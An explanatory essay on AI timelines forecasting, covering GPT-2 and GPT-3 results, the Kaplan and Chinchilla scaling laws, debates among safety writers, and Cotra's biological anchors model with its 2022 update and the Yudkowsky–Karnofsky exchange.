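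A model can learn more than grammar by predicting text. It can predict what follows "17 + 25 =" more accurately if it can add, and the rest of a French translation more accurately if it has learned French.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and publicly questioned whether it was too dangerous to release. Radford, Wu and colleagues had trained it on millions of web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it on standard benchmarks without training it for any of them. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100. It matched or beat three of the four systems they compared it with, without using the benchmark's training set of at least 127,000 examples. Across tasks, each doubling of the parameters raised scores by roughly the same number of points.

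GPT-3 followed in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but used 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many, and trained the model on 300 billion tokens. They mainly wanted to know how well it could pick up a task from examples in its input. To get a translation, for instance, they would give it some English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence. The model would continue the text, with its parameters unchanged. AI researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot when the input has only an instruction.

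| Test | GPT-2, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 4% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), perplexity | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Penn Treebank (general text), perplexity | 35.8 | 20.5 | – |

(Lower perplexity is better.)

On TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 71.2% when given a few examples. The best system trained specifically for the test scored 68.0%, even though it could look things up. GPT-3 also correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from the old SAT, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. When Brown and colleagues asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, the participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

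GPT-3's results were uneven, though. It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another or whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and in longer passages it repeated and contradicted itself. Some of the test material was in its training data, because a bug had kept OpenAI from filtering it all out and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues rescored the tests using only the questions they were sure GPT-3 had not seen, and most results barely changed.

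Few-shot learning impressed researchers more than any single score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability was mostly absent from GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that the ability had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several of them expected much larger models to be even better at learning new skills from examples.

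GPT-3 was much better evidence than AlphaGo for MIRI's view that existing techniques scale up with few obstacles. It could do dozens of tasks instead of playing one board game, and it differed from GPT-2 in hardly anything except scale.

### Deriving the scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect GPT-3 to work. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported on a large set of models of the same general type as GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments varied the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

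When they plotted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of compute, the points fell on a nearly straight line. A straight line with slope −α means that

ln L = α ln C₀ − α ln C, and therefore L = (C₀ / C)^α.

This is a power law. The exponent α sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. C₀ is only the compute at which the line would reach a loss of 1, and it depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens. Plotting loss against parameters or data also gave straight lines.

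| Limiting factor | Fitted law | Drop in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

Each law applies only when the other factors aren't limiting the model's performance. The compute law also assumes that developers choose the best model size for the compute they have. Its unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day, which equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

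For a model trained with 100 petaflop/s-days of compute, the law gives a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 100)^0.050, or 2.11. With 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the loss is 1.88. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, a cut of about 11% from any starting point. In this example, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rises from 12% to 15%. This is slow progress for the money, since halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

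GPT-3 was the first big test of the scaling law. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3 that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which is roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight departure.

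Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape mattered little. With the total number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. This suggested that timelines might not depend on clever new designs. But the type of network still mattered. The LSTM, an older type, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the newer Transformer did, but fell behind on later ones.

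Nobody had a theory to explain these curves, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. They added that without one, it was hard to know when to trust the curves.

They also worked out that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. They recommended spending most of a growing compute budget on larger models. Ten times the compute called for a model more than five times as large but less than twice as much data. Model size took priority even though the data exponent is bigger because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. With data growing so slowly, the data law allowed the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law had it falling as C^−0.05. The compute law would therefore eventually predict a lower loss than the data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days,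 give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that much compute.

### What the Chinchilla paper corrected

The recommendation to put most of the money into larger models turned out to be a mistake. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, developers should increase both the model's size and the amount of training text by a factor of about 3.2.

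They traced the error partly to how training runs end. Developers usually make large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule they fix in advance. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models. If a researcher measures the loss partway through a long schedule, the model hasn't yet had its small final adjustments and looks worse than a model whose schedule was meant to end there. Short runs therefore looked less effective than they were. Many of the earlier models were also very small, under 100 million parameters, and the best model size didn't follow a perfectly straight line as budgets grew.

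Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best split. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted all the results to one formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The best model size rose as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 in the three methods, compared with C^0.73 in the earlier paper.

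DeepMind researchers tested their scaling laws using Gopher, the company's 280-billion-parameter model, as the comparison. The laws implied that the same compute would produce a better model if the model were about a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text, so the researchers built one and named it Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
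| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high school reading tests) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and worse in four. It also took less compute to run because it was smaller. The comparison covers only two large models, and Chinchilla had seen more text that might contain test answers, but these limitations are unlikely to explain an advantage across so many subjects. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the data, questioned the reported confidence intervals. One ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which seems too narrow for a few hundred training runs. The case for growing model size and training data in equal proportion doesn't depend on that interval,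 since the other two methods support it more directly.

The correction gave reasons to expect both shorter and longer timelines. Developers had been wasting a lot of compute, so they could make quick gains without buying more chips. But they would also need far more text than expected. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as GPT-3 had. The correction also showed the risk of extrapolation, since for two years developers had trained most large models according to a rule that fitted its data very well but led them to use compute poorly.

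Progress on the exam questions was faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed 63.4% in March 2022, fifteen months early.

### Turning a curve into a date

If an ability appears once developers train a model with enough compute, then when it appears depends on money and chips, and people have decades of data on both. The compute in the largest training run equals the dollars spent on it times the operations each dollar buys. Someone who can say how much compute AGI needs, and how fast those two factors grow, can calculate the year it would arrive.

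GPT-3 cost very roughly $5 million to train. As a made-up example, suppose that spending on the largest training run grows steadily from that level to $5 billion by 2030 and then stops growing, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years.

| Compute AGI needs, compared with GPT-3 | Year it becomes available |
|---|---|
| 10,000 times as much | about 2030 |
| 1 million times as much | about 2045 |
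| 100 million times as much | about 2061 |

Spending accounts for most of the early growth in compute, since a company can raise its budget a thousandfold much faster than engineers can make chips a thousand times cheaper. So if GPT-3 led companies to spend more on training, it could bring AGI closer even if it contained no important new idea. Better algorithms would move all the dates earlier, because they let developers get the same result with less compute.

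This was a new kind of argument for most of the safety community. Forecasters in the expert surveys had mostly given impressions, and MIRI had counted breakthroughs. Anyone who disagreed with such a calculation could name the number they would change. The researcher Ajeya Cotra was already working in this area, and Kaplan and colleagues thank her for feedback on their paper. Her biological anchors model, which appeared later in 2020, does the calculation in far more detail.

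### What the laws couldn't predict

The first column of that table is a guess. The scaling laws don't help improve it, because they predict a model's loss, and nobody knew what loss would correspond to AGI or whether any loss would.

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss leads to better performance on real language tasks, and that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this to the economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

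GPT-3's arithmetic is a good example of such a change. OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes and tested each on arithmetic. As *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* recounts, the six smallest, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, got less than 20% of two-digit additions right. The next, with 13 billion, got about half, and the full model, with 175 billion, got all of them. On three-digit addition, accuracy rose from under 10% to 80% between the last two. By the parameter law, the loss should fall by about 18% between those sizes. This is the largest drop between neighboring models because it is the largest jump in size, but it lies on the same smooth curve as the others. Someone with a perfect forecast of the loss could not have known from that alone that the model would learn to add at this point.

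Memorization doesn't seem to explain the jump. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake children make when they actually work out a sum. But accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five.

Other abilities followed different patterns. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose smoothly with model size, and no version could reliably spell a word backwards.

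The size of a drop in loss is also a poor measure of its importance. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains that early in training, a model greatly improves its loss by learning which letters are common, but its output is still gibberish. Much later, it learns to refer to Janelle as "she". Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, yet getting it right improves the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. If the same is true of reasoning, the most valuable abilities may come from the smallest improvements in loss, which are the hardest to see on a chart.

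Two people could accept every scaling law and still have median forecasts for AGI decades apart if one thought it needed 10,000 times GPT-3's compute and the other thought it needed 100 million times. GPT-3 made the lower figure easier to take seriously, but it didn't show how much compute AGI would need.

### How safety writers reacted

Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers in the safety community, wrote several posts about GPT-2 in February 2019. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he suggested that prediction is a large part of what brains do. For example, people fill in the blank in "Luke, I am your ___" before they consciously think about it. He said that calling prediction everything the brain does would be an exaggeration, but that it is a pretty general algorithm.

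A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people do the same thing (SSC Podcast, 2019). A careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one changes some words, and a very careful one keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. GPT-2 writes fantasy battles by boiling down many human ones. Alexander thought it did this worse than a person because it was less powerful, not because it was doing a different kind of thing.

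More scale should close the gap if Alexander was right that the difference is one of degree, whereas a larger GPT-2 would only be more fluent if human understanding is a separate process. His comparison with plagiarism makes his view plausible but is weak evidence for it, since different processes can produce similar output. GPT-3's few-shot learning was better evidence, because just making the model larger had produced an ability that GPT-2 mostly lacked.

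Some people saw GPT-2 as good news for alignment. In *Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong user imagined a later version that could write one side of a conversation well enough to pass as human. Developers could then have it imitate many copies of AI safety researchers working on the alignment problem. The user also liked that such a system wouldn't automatically pursue a goal of its own. Another user didn't see how GPT-2 was a step toward passing a demanding version of the Turing test.

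After GPT-3, Gwern made the most ambitious case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training tasks. Gwern had been highly skeptical of such ideas in 2004, and had later expected the scaling curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 passed that size with no sign of a bend.

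He argues that a model first learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together, using up the easy gains at each stage. The remaining mistakes take knowledge or reasoning to avoid, such as having a dead character speak or ice cream melt in the freezer. People can predict English text to within about 0.7 bits per character. A model that matched them on every possible passage, including math lessons and logic puzzles, would, he argues, need all the abilities people use to predict those passages.

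Gwern had never found this argument convincing in the abstract. He pointed out that it shows a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but not whether anyone could train one. Training one might take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing trivia without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it suggested the method was working in practice, at a price governments and large companies could easily afford. By one estimate he cites, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

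He also extrapolated that another thousandfold increase in compute would bring the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, a drop of nearly 30%. He compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had cut the loss in half, from 3.3. But the figure for GPT-2 uses base-2 logarithms and the one for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the step to GPT-3 was a drop of only about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because the next step would then be at least as large as the one that had just impressed people. He said he didn't know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and that as far as he could tell nobody else did either.

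In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, wrote in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that the world might be in an overhang, which he defined as a period when people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't because no one has realized it's possible. When somebody finally does, the result is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that the next step might come fast. He expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

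An overhang, in which the chips already exist and only the decision to use them is missing, would be especially bad for the plan to solve alignment first. If progress had to wait for better chips, researchers could see it coming and would have years to prepare, but in an overhang a few decisions to spend more could remove most of that time. Some people's timelines shortened a great deal in 2020, including those of the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

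Jones was too early. Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) as of March 2022. The biggest had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and judging by its size and training data, it took less than three times as much compute to train. Gwern made the opposite mistake in the same year as Jones. He doubted that many organizations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race, but the same list includes three models from other developers larger than GPT-3.

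### The doubts, and how they have fared

Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) warned that GPT-2's writing was convincing mainly to people who skimmed it. She pointed out that in OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, which an inattentive reader misses. This was a good point about the evidence, since much of the excitement came from samples that people had often picked for their quality and read quickly.

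Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, tested GPT-2 more systematically in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, the same month as the scaling laws. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. It correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but gave English for someone from Hamburg. On a small benchmark of Marcus's own, it got about 20.6% right. Marcus concluded that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them. People understand a sentence by keeping track of what happened to whom, and he thought a system that only predicts would never do this reliably. He called GPT-2 a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches.

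One group of researchers also doubted the returns to scale. Doubling the size of the best model had improved its score on LAMBADA by only 1.5 percentage points, and they argued that making models and datasets vastly larger was not the way forward. Weeks later, GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt, and to 86% with them. Doubts persisted in the safety community too. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, tried again to make the case for lower expectations after abandoning several attempts.

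Most of GPT-2's specific failures didn't last, and people who took them as things language models can't do were wrong about nearly all of them. GPT-3 was good at small sums within months of Marcus's article, and by 2026 language models were proving open conjectures in mathematics. One LessWrong user guessed in *All GPT skills are translation* that GPT-4 or GPT-5 would be very good at connecting words to images, and GPT-4 could describe pictures when it came out in 2023.

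The doubt about prediction itself has held up better. Brown and colleagues shared it, writing in the GPT-3 paper that scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits. They suggested adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning, and other kinds of data such as images, and developers later added all of these. The leading models of 2026 are still trained first to predict text, but much of their skill at long tasks comes from later training that rewards them for getting things right. They still need far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, a weakness the GPT-3 paper also listed.

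Marcus was probably right that prediction alone would not be enough, but this turned out to be a weak reason to expect long timelines, because the extra ingredients were mostly known in 2020 and adding them took a few years rather than decades. Gwern had asked whether GPT-3 would lead to models a hundred times larger that learned from text, video and robotics at once and practiced thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning. He expected the idea to seem ludicrously far-fetched. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" after the question.

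## How did the biological anchors model turn computing power into a date?

By 2020 forecasters could make a fair guess at how much compute a company would be able to buy in 2040, but not at how much it would need to train AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that requirement from biology. Because the human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, she used several biological quantities as rough guides, or anchors, to how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI model.

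The work grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on AI. Cotra posted it on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that the numbers were still changing and asked people not to share its charts on social media, since it wasn't Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report is over 200 pages long with its appendices, and Epoch AI, which published a guide to it in 2022, suspected that few people had read it all. It still became the standard model for arguments about timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and thought every discussion of timelines should start from it.

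Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, not AGI. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that, run in many copies, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated training compute with a formula of three factors:

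C = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. The part in brackets is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and α come from theory and experiments on existing models.

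Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. Cotra used a central figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because machines built by people tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. This gives a value of 10¹⁶ for F, the model's computation per second.

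**Model size.** In most neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. To keep up with human speech or reactions, a model might need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Dividing F by the resulting number of operations per parameter per second gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centered her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in a human brain.

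Cotra set the scaling exponent α at about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many data points. Her results imply that a model of the central size needs very roughly 30 trillion data points.

A data point can be much longer than a word, depending on the horizon length (H). *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's definition of the horizon as how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to it made its performance better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets an answer almost at once, so H is about one second. For a model learning to run a research program, it may take months to tell whether a change helped, so each data point requires months of computation.

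Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A transformative model might have to be good at learning difficult new skills, as people are, and each practice attempt could take months. But developers might shorten this by breaking long tasks into short steps, or by having people rate a model's actions without waiting for the results. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had beaten human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

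Most real tasks mix short- and long-horizon skills, which makes their average horizon hard to guess. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take a second, the same fraction of what is left goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

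She split the range into three hypotheses of equal width on a logarithmic scale. Their median horizons are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. For the shortest, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹ operations,

about 30 million times as much as GPT-3 used.

### The six anchors

These three "neural network" hypotheses use biology only to set the size of the model. Cotra added three others that use biology more directly, and weighted each of the six by her probability that it was the best guide to the minimum compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

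| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
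| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Although the anchors' median compute estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, the medium horizon largely determines the median date, because 35% of the weight lies on anchors that need less compute and 35% on possibilities that need more.

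For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ operations per second by a billion seconds (about 32 years) to get 10²⁴ operations, only about three times what it took to train GPT-3. She raised this figure a thousandfold because AI systems needed much more experience than people. She estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physics.

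Even after this adjustment, the lifetime anchor implied a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Cotra thought some company would have done so if it could. She therefore ruled out amounts of computation below AlphaStar's 10²³ operations and discounted those up to 10²⁷, which moved the anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. Jones disputed almost exactly this reasoning in July 2020, when he argued that transformative AI might be affordable without anyone having noticed. Cotra was probably right about the smallest amounts, since much larger training runs since then have not transformed the economy. But her argument works only if companies know roughly what they would get for the money, and hardly any did before GPT-3.

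The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution produced a genome of about 750 million bytes that builds a brain without specifying each connection. Perhaps the part of a model that needs expensive long-horizon training could be equally small. Cotra was skeptical because, if this were right, a model that learns new video games about as well as a person might have cost only a little over $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to make one.

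To estimate the computation done by evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing about 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations. She thought engineers could almost certainly succeed with less. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft well using less computation than evolution did in a second. For the remaining 10% of cases, in which even 10⁴¹ operations would be too few, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

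Cotra acknowledged that the weights are personal judgments. She gave an 80% chance that no more than the long-horizon amount of compute would be needed, but wrote that she could see how someone else would say one in three.

### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra then projected how much compute the largest training run could use in each year and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

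She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The Manhattan Project and other huge national projects suggested that a country might be willing to spend that much. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. For the medium horizon, she assumed a halving every two years, up to a total reduction of a thousandfold.

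The table follows just the medium-horizon median through these trends. It assumes that the American economy grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Operations per dollar | Operations affordable | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

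In 2025 the largest training run falls short by a factor of about 13 million. By 2044 the gap has closed, just after spending reaches its limit and a few years after algorithmic improvements reach theirs.

Cotra did this calculation with full probability distributions rather than a single median. The anchors that require less computation put some probability in the 2020s and 2030s, while those that require more put much of it late in the century or beyond. Epoch AI reports that the combined model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

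Her near-term probabilities varied widely across the range of assumptions she considered reasonable. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects her estimates for 2036: 2% with conservative assumptions, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. Someone deciding how soon alignment research had to produce results would plan very differently at 2% than at 45%, and choosing between them depended mostly on judgments nobody could check.

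She thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI arriving very early, since it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation. She thought it underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. She put the probability by 2036 at about 15%. Karnofsky had put it at 10% or more in 2016, so on near-term risk the report mostly added a calculation to support a view that people at Open Philanthropy already held.

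### Why Cotra moved to 2040

On August 2, 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra published new estimates.

| Transformative AI by | Cotra in 2020 | Cotra in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% (model output) | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Her median moved by only ten years, but her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. That roughly triples the odds. As she pointed out, this means treating what she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't.

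The first change Cotra (2022) listed in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was a lower bar for what AI would need to do, rather than a new fact about AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, having AI systems at that point that made their field ten times faster would cut this to one year. Automating one profession should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

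The lower bar made short-horizon training look more promising. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She still saw little evidence that developers could train that ability with little computing power. But a model that writes AI code may not need it. The internet is full of code to learn from, and a program shows most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and the failed experiments. A coding model could therefore speed up AI research even if it learned inefficiently, and efficient learners could come later.

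Cotra then added an anchor for what she called GPT-N, a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed data points of about 32 seconds in the middle of its range. A language model's data points are about one second long, so the new anchor needed roughly a thirtieth of the compute. She allowed that developers might add reinforcement learning to text prediction, as long as it took much less compute than the original training.

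She also had smaller reasons. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed, a difference equal to about eight years of falling prices in her model. Carl Shulman had persuaded her that profitable AI products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms than past trends implied, and that AI might speed up the research itself. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and on some benchmarks it had been faster than forecasters expected.

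Other evidence pointed to later dates, though Cotra thought it was much weaker. She had expected companies to make more money from language models by then. Hoffmann and colleagues had also shown that training data should grow in proportion to model size, rather than to its 0.8 power. Under the new rule, a model 1,700 times larger than GPT-3 needs about 1,700 times as much data instead of 390 times, so training it takes more than four times as much computing power as under the old rule.

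It is odd that Chinchilla pushed Cotra's dates later, because it showed how to use compute better. Developers could still train models the old way, so finding a better way should only bring AGI closer. The dates moved later because Cotra based the model's size on the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size should have. Someone who thought AGI needed a certain level of performance, whatever the model's size, would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same result. The biological starting point therefore seems rather fragile.

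Readers also questioned the shape of her new forecast. It gives transformative AI almost a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending was growing quickly in 2022 because it had started low, and that it couldn't keep growing that fast for long once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. If the boom ended without transformative AI, she argued, progress would slow. One reader agreed that growth would eventually slow, but replied that her numbers made sense only if she was quite sure this would happen around 2040. The reader argued that allowing for doubt about the timing would give a smoother curve.

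The new dates led her to consider whether fairly limited AI systems could do a great deal of alignment research in the last months before anyone built systems capable of taking over the world. She wasn't sure how realistic this was.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected AGI to depend on a new way of building AI, which the model's smooth trend for algorithms couldn't represent. Similarly, nobody could build an airplane in 1900 at any price, but many people could by 1920, and an engineer extrapolating the efficiency of 1900's designs would have missed what changed.

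Scott Alexander went through the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In an imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy's side defends the method by saying that it would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky's side answers that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away, and that it will be just as informative as this one.

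Karnofsky replied on December 23, 2021, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He sympathized with parts of the essay but thought most of it attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had calculated when one brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable, without claiming that developers would take that route. The model was still the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgment.

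Karnofsky took this further in a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for bounding timelines. He argued that if simply training an enormous model would probably work by the 2050s, then AI will probably arrive by then, and a cleverer idea would only make it arrive sooner.

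This is a good answer to the airplane argument, since a new paradigm would make the date earlier. But it also means that the model's median should be later than a forecaster's best guess, perhaps by a lot. In 2020 Cotra's overall view was close to the model's output, so she was using it as more than a bound. Yudkowsky's strongest point was that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, many talented people would spend the intervening decades looking for something better and would probably find it. AGI would therefore come sooner than Cotra's median, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it.

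Alexander returned to the argument in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and gave each side some credit. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and progress had mostly come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Around 2024, developers had begun to get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, but Alexander didn't think this was the kind of break Yudkowsky had predicted. Yudkowsky's either-or argument for dates before 2050 had still held up well, and its first possibility had turned out to be the true one.

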